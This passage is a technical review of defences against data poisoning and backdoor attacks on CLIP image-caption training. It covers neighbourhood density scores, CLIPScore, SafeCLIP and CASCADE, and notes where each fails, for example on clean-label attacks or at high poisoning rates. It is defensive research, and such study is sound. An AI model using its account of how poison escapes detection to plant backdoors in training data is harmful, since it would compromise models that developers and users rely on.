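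The adjustment can make poison harder to detect when it lies far from everything else. The nearest clean neighbours of such an image are likely to be unusual images that have distant neighbours themselves. If a poisoned image has a k-distance of 1.0 and its neighbours have k-distances of 0.9, its SLOF is 1.11. An ordinary photograph in a crowded region might have a k-distance of 0.40 and neighbours at 0.35, which gives a SLOF of 1.14, so SLOF ranks the harmless photograph as slightly more suspicious. With a LID of 5, DAO also ranks the photograph higher, scoring it 1.95 and the poisoned image 1.69. K-distance alone ranks the poisoned image as much more suspicious, at 1.0 against 0.40.

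Noise in the LID estimate adds to the problem. If a small vision transformer's embeddings have about the same intrinsic dimension throughout, DAO's exponent mostly adds that noise to the score.

Local scores still protect against flagging every rare but harmless subject. The results so far suggest that this risk is smaller in CLIP embeddings than assumed in theory, at least for weakly trained models. A defender can get k-distance, SLOF and DAO scores from the same neighbour search with almost no extra computation, but can't tell which of the three rankings is best for a given collection without known poison to test them on.

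### Two larger collections

Huang and colleagues repeated some of the tests on CC12M, which has about 12 million web pairs and looser filtering than CC3M, and on RedCaps, which has about 12 million pairs that users posted on Reddit. The clean-label attack was again the hardest to detect, with an AUROC of about 89%. At that AUROC, about 1.3 million clean images in a collection of 12 million pairs would rank as more suspicious than the average poisoned image.

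CC12M and RedCaps vary the captions in a way that a larger slice of CC3M would not. CC3M's captions were heavily cleaned, with names and places replaced by general terms, while RedCaps captions are whatever Reddit users chose to write. Good results on the other attacks therefore suggest that poisoned images are isolated even when captions haven't been cleaned this way. Both collections are still small by current standards, since LAION-400M has more than 30 times as many pairs as either.

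### What earlier detectors rely on

Researchers looked for poison in learned representations for years before applying the idea to CLIP. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) introduced one of the first methods, for image classifiers. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, takes all examples with one label, subtracts their average representation, and uses a singular value decomposition to find the direction along which they vary most. Poisoned examples tend to lie far out along that direction. Removing the most extreme examples often removed all the poison, and the retrained classifier misclassified triggered images at a rate within 1% of a clean-trained network's. The paper presents this trace in the representation as an obstacle for any attacker, because a backdoor can't work without leaving one.

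Later versions of the method also compute the average separately for each label. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for example, does this for models of program code. CLIP data has captions but no labels, so it lacks the grouping that concentrates poisoned examples.

Suppose a class in CIFAR-10 has 5,000 clean images and an attacker adds 500 poisoned ones, so that poison makes up 9% of the class. If the centres of the two groups lie a distance $D$ apart, a poisoned share $p$ adds a variance of

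$$
p(1-p)D^2
$$

along the line between them. Here that is about $0.083D^2$, which may well be enough to make this line the direction of greatest variation. Over a whole web collection with a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the added variance is about $0.001D^2$, some 80 times less.

The similarities that Carlini and Terzis measured imply a total variance of about 0.9 among clean images, and a $D^2$ of about 0.9 if the two centres are roughly perpendicular. Even if the clean variance were spread evenly over 1,000 directions, each direction would hold about as much variance as the poison adds. In practice a few directions hold most of the clean variance, so the direction of greatest variation would reflect an ordinary contrast, such as indoor against outdoor scenes. Neighbour-based scores avoid this problem because they don't require the poison to stand out in the collection as a whole.

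### Anti-Backdoor Learning and the training loss

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) builds on the observation that classifiers learn a backdoor faster than they learn ordinary classes. A checkerboard that always appears with the same label is easy to learn, so the loss on poisoned examples falls early. To widen the gap, the method holds each example's loss near a threshold $\gamma$ during the first phase of training, raising it whenever it drops below $\gamma$. Clean examples stay near $\gamma$, but poisoned ones still fall below it, often to less than 0.5. If $\gamma$ is too large, the model learns the clean task badly, and if it is too small, the two groups do not separate. The defender then sets aside the examples with the lowest loss. Detection requires only the steps up to this point, but the full method has a second phase that trains the model to forget those examples.

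On CLIP, the ranking is only slightly better than chance. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the CASCADE detector, lists an average AUROC of 58% for the ranking over nine attacks, with none above 69%. Several of the individual values are the same as those Huang and colleagues had reported for ResNet-50.

Contrastive training undermines the method in two ways. First, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman found that, early in training, CLIP learns poisoned pairs more slowly than clean ones, so the loss on poisoned pairs is higher during the period when the method relies on it being lower.

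The second is that the loss on a pair depends on what else is in the batch. A classifier can bring its loss on a triggered image close to zero simply by predicting the attacker's label. A CLIP model has to pick out the one caption that came with the image. If two poisoned pairs share a batch, both captions are about bananas and the trigger gives no help in choosing between them. The model can do little better than give each a probability of one half, for a loss of

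$$
-\ln \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.69
$$

With $m$ such pairs the figure is $\ln m$. A clean picture with an unusual caption closely resembles no other pair in the batch, so its loss can be near zero. Sorting by lowest loss would therefore put that picture ahead of the poisoned pairs.

### Cognitive Distillation and minimal masks

*Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (2023) looks for the smallest part of a picture that is enough to produce the model's output. The method, called Cognitive Distillation, fits a mask $m$ to each image, with a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel, and fills the masked-out areas with random colour $\delta$. For an image $x$ and a model $f$, it minimises

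$$
\lVert f(x) - f(x_{cp})\rVert_1 + \alpha\lVert m\rVert_1 + \beta\,\mathrm{TV}(m),
\qquad x_{cp} = x\odot m + \delta\odot(1-m)
$$

The first term keeps the model's output the same on the reduced image $x_{cp}$ as on the original. The second makes the mask small, and the third, the total variation, makes it smooth, so that it consists of a few connected areas instead of scattered pixels. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the terms. An unusually small mask is suspicious because a classifier needs a good part of a dog to recognise it, while a backdoored classifier may need only the checkerboard.

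This method also did worse than the density scores on CLIP, probably because $f(x)$ is now a whole embedding instead of a set of class scores. An embedding carries information about the background, the style and the other objects in the scene, and the mask has to preserve all of it. This applies to poisoned images too, since two triggered images in Carlini and Terzis's model had a similarity of 0.78, not 1, so the rest of the picture still had some influence. Clean and poisoned images therefore both need fairly large masks, and their mask sizes differ less.

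The amount of computation is a further obstacle, because the mask must be optimised separately for each image. If this takes 100 steps, scoring the collection requires as many forward and backward passes as 100 rounds of training on it. A neighbour search needs only one forward pass per image and a table of distances.

Poor handling of the older methods is unlikely to explain these results, because Yige Li, first author on *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, and Hanxun Huang, first author on the Cognitive Distillation paper, both worked on the CLIP study.

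### How the poisoning rate changes the result

Most of the tests used poisoning rates of 0.1% or less. Huang and colleagues also tested progressively higher rates, and those results raise problems for the explanation of why the method works.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images in a batch of 2,048 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | LID: 99.29% |
| 1% | 20 | LID: 0.29% |
| 5% | 102 | Density-based detection still near 100% |
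| 10% | 205 | SLOF: 63% with k = 16, recovers with k = 256 |

LID changes most between the two poisoning rates. An AUROC of 0.29% means that nearly every poisoned image scored lower than nearly every clean one, so the score still separates the two groups, and reversing the ranking would give 99.71%. But a defender who does not know the poisoning rate does not know whether to flag high or low scores. Somewhere between the two rates the AUROC presumably passes through 50%, where neither choice helps.

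The reversal follows from the formula for LID, which compares the distance to each neighbour with the distance to the sixteenth. For an isolated image, all 16 neighbours are far away and at nearly the same distance. If the logarithms of the ratios average −0.02, LID is 50. If four of the neighbours are instead other poisoned images at a distance of 0.66, and the sixteenth is still a clean image at 1.20, each of the four contributes $\ln(0.66/1.20) \approx -0.60$. The average then drops to about −0.16, and LID falls to about 6. At a poisoning rate of only 0.2%, a batch contains four other poisoned images on average. LID can therefore start to reverse well before poisoned images fill all 16 places.

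SLOF and k-distance depend on the sixteenth neighbour being far away. With $k = 16$, detection is still near 100% at a poisoning rate of 5%, where a poisoned image shares its batch with about 100 others and all 16 of its nearest neighbours can be poisoned. A clean sixteenth neighbour therefore cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, detection should break down at a rate of about 0.8%, the masking point calculated earlier.

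K-distance can still detect poisoned images that cluster together, because the cluster can be looser than the neighbourhood of a typical clean image. Masking hides a poisoned image only if the other poisoned images are as close to it as a clean image's neighbours are to the clean image. In Carlini and Terzis's model, triggered images were about 0.66 apart on average, compared with 1.34 for two random clean images, but a photograph of a living room may have 16 other living rooms within 0.5. The attack may also loosen the cluster, since the training loss pushes each poisoned image away from the captions of the other poisoned pairs in its batch, and a higher poisoning rate puts more of those pairs in each batch.

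This explanation does not account for SLOF, which divides an image's k-distance by those of its neighbours. In a cluster that is equally loose throughout, the ratio is about 1, the same as for clean data. SLOF could still detect the cluster if its density were uneven. Suppose 20 of 100 poisoned images form a core in which k-distances are 0.4, and the other 80 lie around it at 0.7, with their nearest neighbours in the core. The outer images then have a SLOF of 1.75, but the core images still score about 1, so the AUROC would be nearer 90% than 100%. The explanation is therefore incomplete, and a defender should not assume that detection will always work below the 0.8% figure or always fail above it.

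The results at 10% poisoning fit the simple account better. A batch then holds about 205 poisoned images, more than 16 but fewer than 256. With $k = 256$, the neighbourhood must extend beyond the poisoned cluster into the clean data, and SLOF works again.

Unlike the researchers who tested $k = 256$, a defender would not know the poisoning rate. Starting with a large $k$ could make detection harder, because 256 neighbours are an eighth of the batch and few clean subjects are that common. Many of an ordinary image's neighbours would therefore also be distant images of other subjects, which reduces the contrast with poisoned images. Running the detector at several values of $k$ takes little compute, and a group of images that stands out at 256 but not at 16 would suggest a large poisoned cluster. Such high poisoning rates are unlikely in web data. To reach 10% of CC3M, an attacker would have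 to plant 230,000 pairs, a thousand times as many as the patch attack needed with ResNet-50.

### Independent figures for DAO

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one research group. The closest thing to an outside check is the CASCADE paper, in which Chen and colleagues report an average AUROC of 92.9% for DAO across nine attacks on CC3M. They report using a ResNet-50 encoder, a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and the official code for the competing methods.

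If the figures are accurate, they would fill a gap. The study's clean-trained model reaches 59.7% on ImageNet, more than three times the accuracy of the models that Huang and colleagues trained. The study's very low learning rate suggests that it fine-tuned an existing CLIP model on the poisoned pairs instead of training one from scratch. Many developers with limited resources work this way, and the original DAO experiments did not cover it.

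But the figures cannot count as a replication. The DAO values for the patch, blend, warp and periodic-pattern attacks (0.9527, 0.8450, 0.9559 and 0.9606) are identical to those Huang and colleagues published for ViT-B/16, a different encoder trained on differently poisoned data. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to match to four decimal places on all four attacks.

Two of the values also contradict other numbers in the same table. For the patch attack, Chen and colleagues report that DAO catches every poisoned pair at a false positive rate of 2.06%. From that point on, the curve that defines the AUROC runs along the top of the graph, so the area beneath it must be at least

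$$
1 - 0.0206 = 0.9794
$$

The table gives an AUROC of 0.9527. For the blend attack it gives 0.8450, but the false positive rate implies a minimum of 0.9667. The false positive rates and AUROC values for these attacks cannot come from the same set of scores. In a further test, DAO's true positive rate on the patch attack is 98.16% at all four poisoning rates (0.3%, 0.4%, 0.5% and 0.6%), which would be a strange coincidence.

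The earlier study has no results for the other five attacks. On these, DAO's AUROC ranges from 82.7% to 97.1% and is again lowest on a clean-label attack. These figures may be new measurements, and they fit the general pattern, but the problems in the rest of the table make it hard to give them much weight.

Huang and colleagues have released their code and a set of backdoored models, so another group could check the scores by recomputing them, without training any models. The group would not get exactly the same images, because some links are dead. Testing whether the results hold for other training runs would require training new models.

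### Small models and a rare target

The models in the main experiments had a clean accuracy of about 17%, and it is unclear how better models would change the results. A stronger encoder should place pictures of the same subject closer together, which would make isolated images stand out more. But it would also separate pictures by finer differences, so an unusual but harmless picture might have fewer close neighbours. The drop from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 shows that the choice of encoder matters, but it could be due to the architecture, to training a vision transformer on too little data, or to both. Vision transformers usually need more data than convolutional networks, and 2.3 million pairs is very little for one.

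In most of the tests the attacker's target was "banana", which few web captions mention. A common target such as "dog" might be harder to detect. If 2% of the collection shows dogs, a batch of 2,048 has about 40 dog pictures, and a triggered image that lands near them would have many neighbours. In Bansal and colleagues' model the triggered images formed their own cluster, which suggests that they would stay apart from real dog pictures, but that model's target was also "banana".

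Huang and colleagues say the method can handle billions of samples. This is plausible in terms of computing time, which grows in proportion to the number of images. With a billion images and a batch of 2,048, the search needs about 2 trillion distances, fewer than comparing all the CC3M images with one another. However, accuracy may be too low at that scale. If an attack needs a few hundred poisoned pairs whatever the size of the collection, an AUROC of 99.9% on a billion pairs would still rank the poisoned images below a million clean ones on average.

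## Scoring a pair by whether image and caption agree

The most obvious flaw in a dirty-label pair is that its caption doesn't match its image, which neighbourhood scores don't measure. CLIPScore measures the match as the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the caption. A defender can compute it for every pair with one pass through the two encoders and no neighbour search, then treat the lowest-scoring pairs as suspicious. A CLIP model that hasn't learned the backdoor gives a low score to a street scene with a checkerboard in the corner and the caption "a photo of a banana".

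### Why the sign depends on the encoder

An encoder trained on the poisoned pairs can give the same pair a high score, because the contrastive loss trains it to do so. Suppose the clean encoder gives the street scene and its caption a similarity of 0.12, while ordinary pairs average 0.25. Once the encoder associates the checkerboard with "banana", the score might rise to 0.30, because the checkerboard predicts its caption more reliably than most web pictures predict theirs. A defender who then removes the lowest-scoring 10% of pairs deletes harmless ones with poor captions and keeps the poisoned ones.

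The experiments establish that the signal disappears, but the evidence that it reverses is weaker. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman found that poisoned and clean pairs were inseparable after one ordinary pass over the data, but this does not mean that the poisoned pairs scored higher. The loss ranking from *Anti-Backdoor Learning* provides indirect evidence of what happens later, since pairs with high similarity usually have low loss. With ResNet-50, Huang and colleagues measured AUROCs for this ranking from 28% on the patch attack to 64% on the clean-label attack. So over the first ten passes, the patch attack's pairs mostly had a higher loss than clean pairs, while those of most other attacks had a slightly lower one. A defender who does not know the attack cannot tell which end of such a ranking to inspect.

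The defender has to compute CLIPScore either with an outside encoder that was not trained on the suspect data or with the new model very early in training. Neighbourhood scores instead require a model that has fully learned the backdoor.

The outside encoder can itself be poisoned, as long as its backdoor uses a different trigger, and still give the checkerboard pair a low score. But public encoders are often trained on the same web sources as the suspect collection and can pick up the same false associations. For example, Huang and colleagues recovered a trigger based on the repeated birthday-cake picture both from their own CC3M model and from an OpenCLIP model trained on CC12M.

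### The relevance filter

Yang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, used an outside encoder. They studied fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing CLIP model further on a smaller dataset. Their attack has no trigger. It pairs captions about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes, so that a search for sheep returns aeroplanes. With 125 such pairs (0.08%) in Flickr-PASCAL, a dataset of captioned photographs, fine-tuning moved the highest-ranked aeroplane from about 48th to about second in the results for a sheep caption.

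The filter has four steps:

1. Take a pretrained CLIP model other than the one under attack. The experiment used a ViT-B/16 encoder to protect a ViT-B/32 model.
2. Compute the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, between each image and its caption.
3. Check a random sample of pairs by hand and choose a cut-off.
4. Remove every pair above the cut-off and fine-tune on the rest.

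Distances centred on about 0.75 for clean pairs and 0.85 for poisoned ones, which correspond to CLIPScores of 0.25 and 0.15. Even a good match can score as low as 0.25 because the loss depends only on differences between similarities. With the cut-off at a distance of 0.80, the highest-ranked aeroplane image fell to about 49th. Ordinary searches still returned the right image in the top ten for 97.0% of captions, compared with 97.1% for a model fine-tuned on clean data.

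This test was favourable because people wrote the Flickr-PASCAL captions to describe the pictures, so clean pairs match well, and an aeroplane with a caption about sheep is an obvious mismatch. The cut-off is also hard to choose from a hand-checked sample. At a poisoning rate of 0.08%, 1,000 random pairs contain fewer than one poisoned pair on average, so the sample shows the range of clean scores but not of poisoned ones. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman object that the right cut-off differs between attacks, and that the filter requires a clean pretrained model. This requirement matters less for fine-tuning than for training from scratch, because a developer who fine-tunes already relies on a pretrained model.

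### Why clean and poisoned scores overlap

Web captions often describe little of what a picture shows. A beach photograph may be captioned "the perfect start to our holiday", and a product picture may have only a model number. These pairs get low scores although nobody has tampered with them. Broken links produce even worse matches, and the placeholder pictures they leave in CC3M are as badly mismatched with their captions as any dirty-label pair. A poisoned pair can also match by accident, for instance if the attacker puts the trigger on a picture of a fruit stall and the attacker's caption fits that picture.

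Even when clean and poisoned scores overlap only slightly, catching the last few poisoned pairs means flagging many clean ones. Suppose both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the mean is 0.25 for clean pairs and 0.15 for poisoned pairs. The AUROC is then about 99%. Flagging every pair that scores below 0.20 catches 95% of the poisoned pairs and flags 5% of the clean ones. To catch all but one of 230 poisoned pairs, the defender would have to raise the cut-off to about 0.229, which flags 24% of the clean pairs, or about 550,000 of the 2.3 million in CC3M.

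On CC3M, Chen and colleagues report that CLIPScore detects the patch attack with an AUROC of 99.6%, but a cut-off that catches every poisoned pair also flags 34% of clean pairs. Over nine attacks, the AUROC averages 96.1% and the share of clean pairs flagged averages 46%. Chen and colleagues built CASCADE, which adds a second signal from the captions, largely to deal with this overlap between clean and poisoned scores.

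These figures come from the same table as the contradictory DAO values, so they need outside support. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides some, because it introduces another filter and tests CLIPScore as a baseline. CLIPScore caught 97.4% of the patch attack's poisoned pairs at a false positive rate of 4.6%. On the attack that the relevance filter was designed for, it caught 99.7% at 4.7%. CLIPScore therefore still works well on crude mismatches when it uses a good pretrained encoder.

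### SafeCLIP's warm-up and two training sets

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman designed SafeCLIP, the method in *Better Safe than Sorry*, for a defender who trains from scratch and has no trusted encoder. After a warm-up, the model being trained scores its own training data. The warm-up must teach it enough to recognise a good match without teaching it the backdoor.

For the first five passes, the image encoder trains only on images and the text encoder only on captions. In its basic form, this kind of training asks the encoder to match a picture with an altered copy of itself, out of all the altered copies in the batch. SafeCLIP replaces the picture with its nearest neighbour from a pool of other images. Write $z_i$ for the embedding of picture $i$, $z_i^+$ for that of its altered copy and $\mathrm{NN}(z_i)$ for the nearest neighbour in the pool. The loss for the picture is

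$$
\mathcal{L}_i = -\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{NN}(z_i)\cdot z_i^+/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\mathrm{NN}(z_i)\cdot z_k^+/\tau}}
$$

The text encoder does the same with captions. Cat pictures end up near other cat pictures, and captions about planes near other captions about planes. The model cannot learn to associate a checkerboard with "banana" at this stage, because it never compares a picture with a caption. The pool is meant to stop triggered images from clustering around their shared trigger.

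The model then trains for one pass over all pairs with the ordinary CLIP loss, at a learning rate of 0.000005, a hundredth of the normal rate. This is enough to link large groups, such as cat pictures and cat captions, while the image-caption similarity of the few poisoned pairs stays low.

Without this pass, SafeCLIP classified 12.3% of the poisoned pairs as safe, because the image and caption embeddings were not yet aligned. One pass reduced this to 0.09%, but a second raised it to 6.8%, even at the low learning rate.

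To divide the data, SafeCLIP fits a Gaussian mixture to the similarities, which means that it describes their distribution as the sum of two bell curves. Let the upper curve have weight $\phi_1$, mean $\mu_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$, and the lower curve $\phi_2$, $\mu_2$ and $\sigma_2$. The probability that a pair with similarity $s$ belongs to the upper curve is

$$
p(s) = \frac{\phi_1\,\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\phi_1\,\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\phi_2\,\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)}
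$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a normal curve at $s$. Pairs with $p(s)$ above 0.9 form the safe set and all others the risky set. If the curves have equal weights, means of 0.3 and 0.1 and standard deviations of 0.05, a pair with similarity 0.25 has a probability of 98% and counts as safe. A pair at 0.22 has 83% and counts as risky.

The two curves separate good matches from mediocre ones, not clean pairs from poisoned ones, because at a poisoning rate of 0.05% the poison is too rare to shape either curve. Most web pairs are mediocre matches, and in a subset of one million CC3M pairs, the safe set began with only 11.4% of the data. On average, it contained less than one of the roughly 500 poisoned pairs. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 enlarged the safe set to 45% of the data but made its poisoned share 17 times as high.

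SafeCLIP can use such a strict threshold because it does not discard the risky set. It trains on the safe pairs with the CLIP loss, and on the risky images and captions separately, as in the warm-up. After each pass, it scores the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the data. A poisoned image can therefore stay in training for a long time without the model learning to match it with its false caption. SafeCLIP's extra steps, including the five warm-up passes, add about 30% to the training time.

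The SafeCLIP paper tested its method on CC3M with a ResNet-50 encoder and poisoning rates of 0.05% to 0.15%. The success rates of five attacks fell from 58–100% to at most 0.3%, and average zero-shot accuracy over ten datasets was about one percentage point higher than with ordinary training. Huang and colleagues later found that SafeCLIP gave much weaker protection against several triggers.

### How well SafeCLIP ranks poisoned pairs

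Huang and colleagues also tested SafeCLIP's detection step on its own, using its similarities after the warm-up as suspicion scores. The table gives the AUROC in percent. The CC12M and RedCaps models use ResNet-50.

| Attack | CC3M, ResNet-50 | CC3M, ViT-B/16 | CC12M | RedCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 83.4 | 85.9 | 88.7 | 78.1 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 85.8 | 84.6 | 88.3 | 76.5 |
| Targeted poisoning | 81.7 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 89.7 |
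| Blend | 57.0 | 47.6 | 30.3 | 35.6 |
| Filter (Nashville) | 46.4 | 61.8 | 25.9 | 6.2 |
| Clean-label patch | 46.9 | 44.2 | 40.9 | 44.7 |

Even 83% on the patch attack is poor for this task, because catching 95% of those pairs would mean flagging 53% of the clean ones. Chen and colleagues report the same 53% as the rate for catching every poisoned pair, so their SafeCLIP results do not count as a second measurement. Plain CLIPScore from a pretrained encoder did much better on patches in the two studies that tested it. This is unsurprising, because SafeCLIP's warm-up compares each image with its caption only once, at a very low learning rate.

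The score fails on the clean-label attack because the caption fits the picture. All four values are slightly below 50%, so these pairs match a little better than average. Captions that name a visible object probably fit their pictures better than typical web captions do. SafeCLIP's own test is consistent with the score's failure on this attack. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman added triggers to correctly captioned images in the one-million-pair subset, and 94.5% of them landed in the risky set, but so did about 89% of all pairs.

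Chen and colleagues report a higher AUROC of 78.6% for CLIPScore on a "label-consistent" attack. The original version of that attack also distorts the images to make their content harder to recognise, which could lower their match with the captions and explain the difference.

The blend and filter results are stranger, because the captions in these attacks are wrong. On RedCaps, 6% for the filter means that nearly every poisoned pair matched better than nearly every clean one. Huang and colleagues do not explain this. The warm-up may group the filtered pictures by their unusual colours, which cover the whole image and survive cropping. The low-rate pass would then link this group to the banana captions just as it links cats to cat captions. The warp also covers the whole image, but it may be too subtle to form a group. If this explanation is right, SafeCLIP has already begun to learn the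 backdoor by the time it computes its scores, so the poisoned pairs score higher than the clean ones.

The same process could explain why SafeCLIP works less well against larger amounts of poison. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman write that the warm-up no longer separated most poisoned pairs at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. In CC3M that would be more than 10,000 pairs, perhaps enough for the low-rate pass to treat them as an ordinary subject. SafeCLIP did reduce a patch attack's success to 0% at the same rate on MSCOCO, but there the rate amounts to only about 400 pairs.

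### Poisoned pairs with plausible captions

Some newer attacks keep image and caption in agreement, as clean-label attacks do. Li and colleagues tested CLIPScore on eight attacks on image-text training, flagging about 5% of the clean pairs each time. It caught between 94% and 100% of the poisoned pairs in five of the attacks, but only 26% in BadCLIP++, 9% in Text-Guided Backdoor and 1% in C² Attack. CLIPScore flagged C² Attack's poisoned pairs less often than clean pairs, so the poisoned pairs matched better than ordinary web pairs.

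CLIPScore caught an average of 36.5% of poisoned examples across all 19 attacks in the study. For the eight attacks on image-text training, the average was about 66%. The other 11 targeted other kinds of training, mostly the fine-tuning of models that generate text about images. The study's results are inconsistent for BadCLIP, one of the eight. CLIPScore caught 98% of BadCLIP's poisoned pairs in the main comparison, but 13% or less in a separate experiment with a similar false positive rate. The two experiments may have used different versions of the attack.

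Li and colleagues argue that CLIPScore measures whether a single pair is plausible, while an attack's success depends on the combined effect of many pairs. A few hundred pairs can each look normal yet all push the model towards the same false association.

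## Combining caption mismatch with caption clustering

Pairs that push a model towards the same false association usually have captions about the same subject. CASCADE, the detector that Chen and colleagues published in August 2026, uses this similarity as a clue alongside mismatch. Its first stage finds the pairs whose captions fit their images worst, and its second stage checks whether other doubtful captions resemble the captions of those pairs.

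Both stages use pretrained encoders, so the defender does not have to train a poisoned model first. Chen and colleagues report that detection on CC3M takes 12 minutes. Computing neighbourhood scores takes about 15 minutes on four GPUs, but Huang and colleagues first spent roughly 100 GPU-hours training each model that supplied the embeddings.

### Measuring the mismatch

A low CLIPScore can mean that the caption is false, or that the picture matches no caption well. To tell these cases apart, CASCADE estimates how well a good caption would score. A mapping network takes the image embedding $u$ and predicts a caption embedding $\hat v$. CASCADE then compares the image's similarity to this prediction with its similarity to the real caption's embedding $v$:

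$$
\Delta = \left|\cos(u,\hat v)-\cos(u,v)\right|
$$

Suppose a triggered street scene has a similarity of 0.30 with its predicted caption and 0.12 with its given caption, "a photo of a banana", a gap of 0.18. A blurred but honestly captioned picture might have a similarity of 0.18 with its predicted caption and 0.15 with its given one, a gap of 0.03. The two pairs differ by only 0.03 in CLIPScore but by 0.15 in the gap.

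The gap is an absolute value, so a caption that fits much better than the prediction also gets a large gap. If the network predicts something vague for a photograph of a rare bird (0.18) and the real caption names the species (0.33), the gap is 0.15, almost as large as the street scene's.

The mapping network comes from ClipCap, a captioning model that learned to convert CLIP's image embeddings into input that the language model GPT-2 uses to write a caption. Chen and colleagues state that the network's output lies in the same space as CLIP's caption embeddings, but they do not explain why this training would have that result. The choice of captioning model seems to matter little. With each of the five they tried, the model trained on the filtered data had an attack success rate of 0% on all four attacks.

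### Accepted, doubtful and reference pairs

CASCADE fits a Gaussian mixture to the gaps, as SafeCLIP does to similarities, but with three curves instead of two. It then divides the pairs into three groups:

- It accepts a pair as clean if the pair belongs to the curve with the lowest average gap with a probability above 0.8.
- It puts the 100 pairs with the largest gaps into a reference set and presumes them to be poisoned.
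- It treats all other pairs as doubtful and passes them to stage two.

Suppose the curves have weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, means of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.18, and standard deviations of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. A pair with a gap of 0.05 has an 87% probability of belonging to the curve with the lowest mean, so CASCADE accepts it. At a gap of 0.06, the probability falls to 73%, and the pair is doubtful.

With a single curve, every pair would belong to it with certainty, and stage one would accept everything outside the reference set. Chen and colleagues measured AUROCs of only 0.6 to 0.8 with one curve. Three curves worked best, and results gradually worsened with more than three.

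Stage one accepts few pairs, so whether most clean pairs are kept depends on stage two. A model trained only on the pairs from stage one reached about 30% accuracy on ImageNet, half that of a model trained on clean data.

### Testing captions with conformal p-values

A conformal p-value measures how unusual a new item is compared with a set of reference items. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) uses legitimate financial transactions as the references in its running example, so a small p-value marks a new transaction as possible fraud. CASCADE instead uses pairs presumed to be poisoned as its references, so a small p-value marks a caption as clean.

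The test looks only at the captions. Write $v_1,\dots,v_q$ for the embeddings of the reference captions, with $q = 100$. The score of a doubtful caption is 1 minus its average similarity to them:

$$
A(v) = 1-\frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\cos(v,v_i)
$$

Each reference caption gets a score $A_i$ in the same way, from its similarity to the other 99. The p-value is

$$
p(v) = \frac{1+\#\{i : A_i \ge A(v)\}}{1+q}
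$$

where $\#$ counts the references that are at least as unusual as the doubtful caption. CASCADE accepts the pair as clean if $p(v) \le \epsilon$, a cut-off that the defender chooses, and flags it otherwise.

Suppose the reference captions nearly all mention bananas, with scores around 0.20. The doubtful caption "a ripe banana on a plate" scores 0.22, and 35 references score at least as high, so its p-value is 36/101, or about 0.36. The caption "the harbour at sunset" scores 0.70. Only two references score at least as high, both clean pairs included by mistake, so its p-value is 3/101, or about 0.03. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, CASCADE flags the banana caption and accepts the harbour one.

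With 100 references, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. If a defender set $\epsilon = 0.005$ to miss at most 0.5% of the poisoned pairs, no caption could pass, and CASCADE would flag every doubtful pair. Bashari and colleagues note that the smallest p-value shrinks only in proportion to the number of references. CASCADE cannot easily use more references because larger sets are less pure. Across eight attacks, 92% to 98% of the pairs in a set of 100 were poisoned, compared with 81% to 92% in a set of 400.

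Stage two does not use the image, so it also flags real banana photographs with accurate captions if stage one was inconclusive about them. The false positives can therefore include the pairs from which the model would learn what a banana looks like.

### What the guarantee covers

The conformal test comes with a theorem. If a poisoned pair and the reference pairs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as with random draws from one source, then

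$$
\Pr(p \le \epsilon \mid \text{the pair is poisoned}) \le \epsilon
$$

This guarantee limits the share of poisoned pairs that CASCADE accepts as clean, but not the share of clean pairs it flags, so a detector that flagged the whole dataset would satisfy it. In the usual version of the test, the references are normal items, and the same theorem limits false alarms.

Chen and colleagues write that with $\epsilon = 0.05$, at most 5% of poisoned pairs can pass "even in the worst case", but the theorem guarantees this limit only on average over all the reference sets that a defender might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point this out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. A defender has only one reference set. By a binomial calculation, about 44% of sets of 100 randomly drawn poisoned references would let through more than 5% of the poisoned pairs at this $\epsilon$,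 and about 9% would let through more than 8%. Testing thousands of pairs does not average this out, because CASCADE compares all of them with the same 100 captions.

Bates and colleagues also describe p-values that are valid for a given reference set with a chosen level of confidence, though using them can make the test less sensitive. In CASCADE, a less sensitive test would flag more clean pairs.

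The theorem also does not apply to pairs that CASCADE accepts in stage one, since stage two never tests them. If stage one accepted 3% of the poisoned pairs and stage two accepted 5% of the rest, CASCADE would accept almost 8% of them overall.

Two of Chen and colleagues' results are difficult to reconcile. BadCLIP, an attack that optimises its trigger to bring images closer to the target's captions, still succeeded 89.27% of the time after training only on the pairs accepted in stage one, so those pairs must have included enough poisoned ones to plant the backdoor. After both stages, the attack succeeded only 0.26% of the time. Chen and colleagues describe stage two as filtering out the remaining poison, but in their published algorithm this stage only adds pairs to the accepted group and never removes any. Adding clean data could weaken a backdoor, but the experiments described earlier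 suggest that the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share.

### Extreme and impure references

CASCADE picks pairs with the largest gaps as its references instead of drawing them at random. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, about 16,500 of CC3M's 3.3 million pairs would be poisoned. The gap depends partly on the caption, so some wordings are probably more common among the references than among all the poisoned pairs. If "a drawing of a banana" fits photographs worse than "a photo of a banana", most of the references could be captions that mention drawings. Captions that mention photos would then look unusual, and CASCADE could accept more than $\epsilon$ of them.

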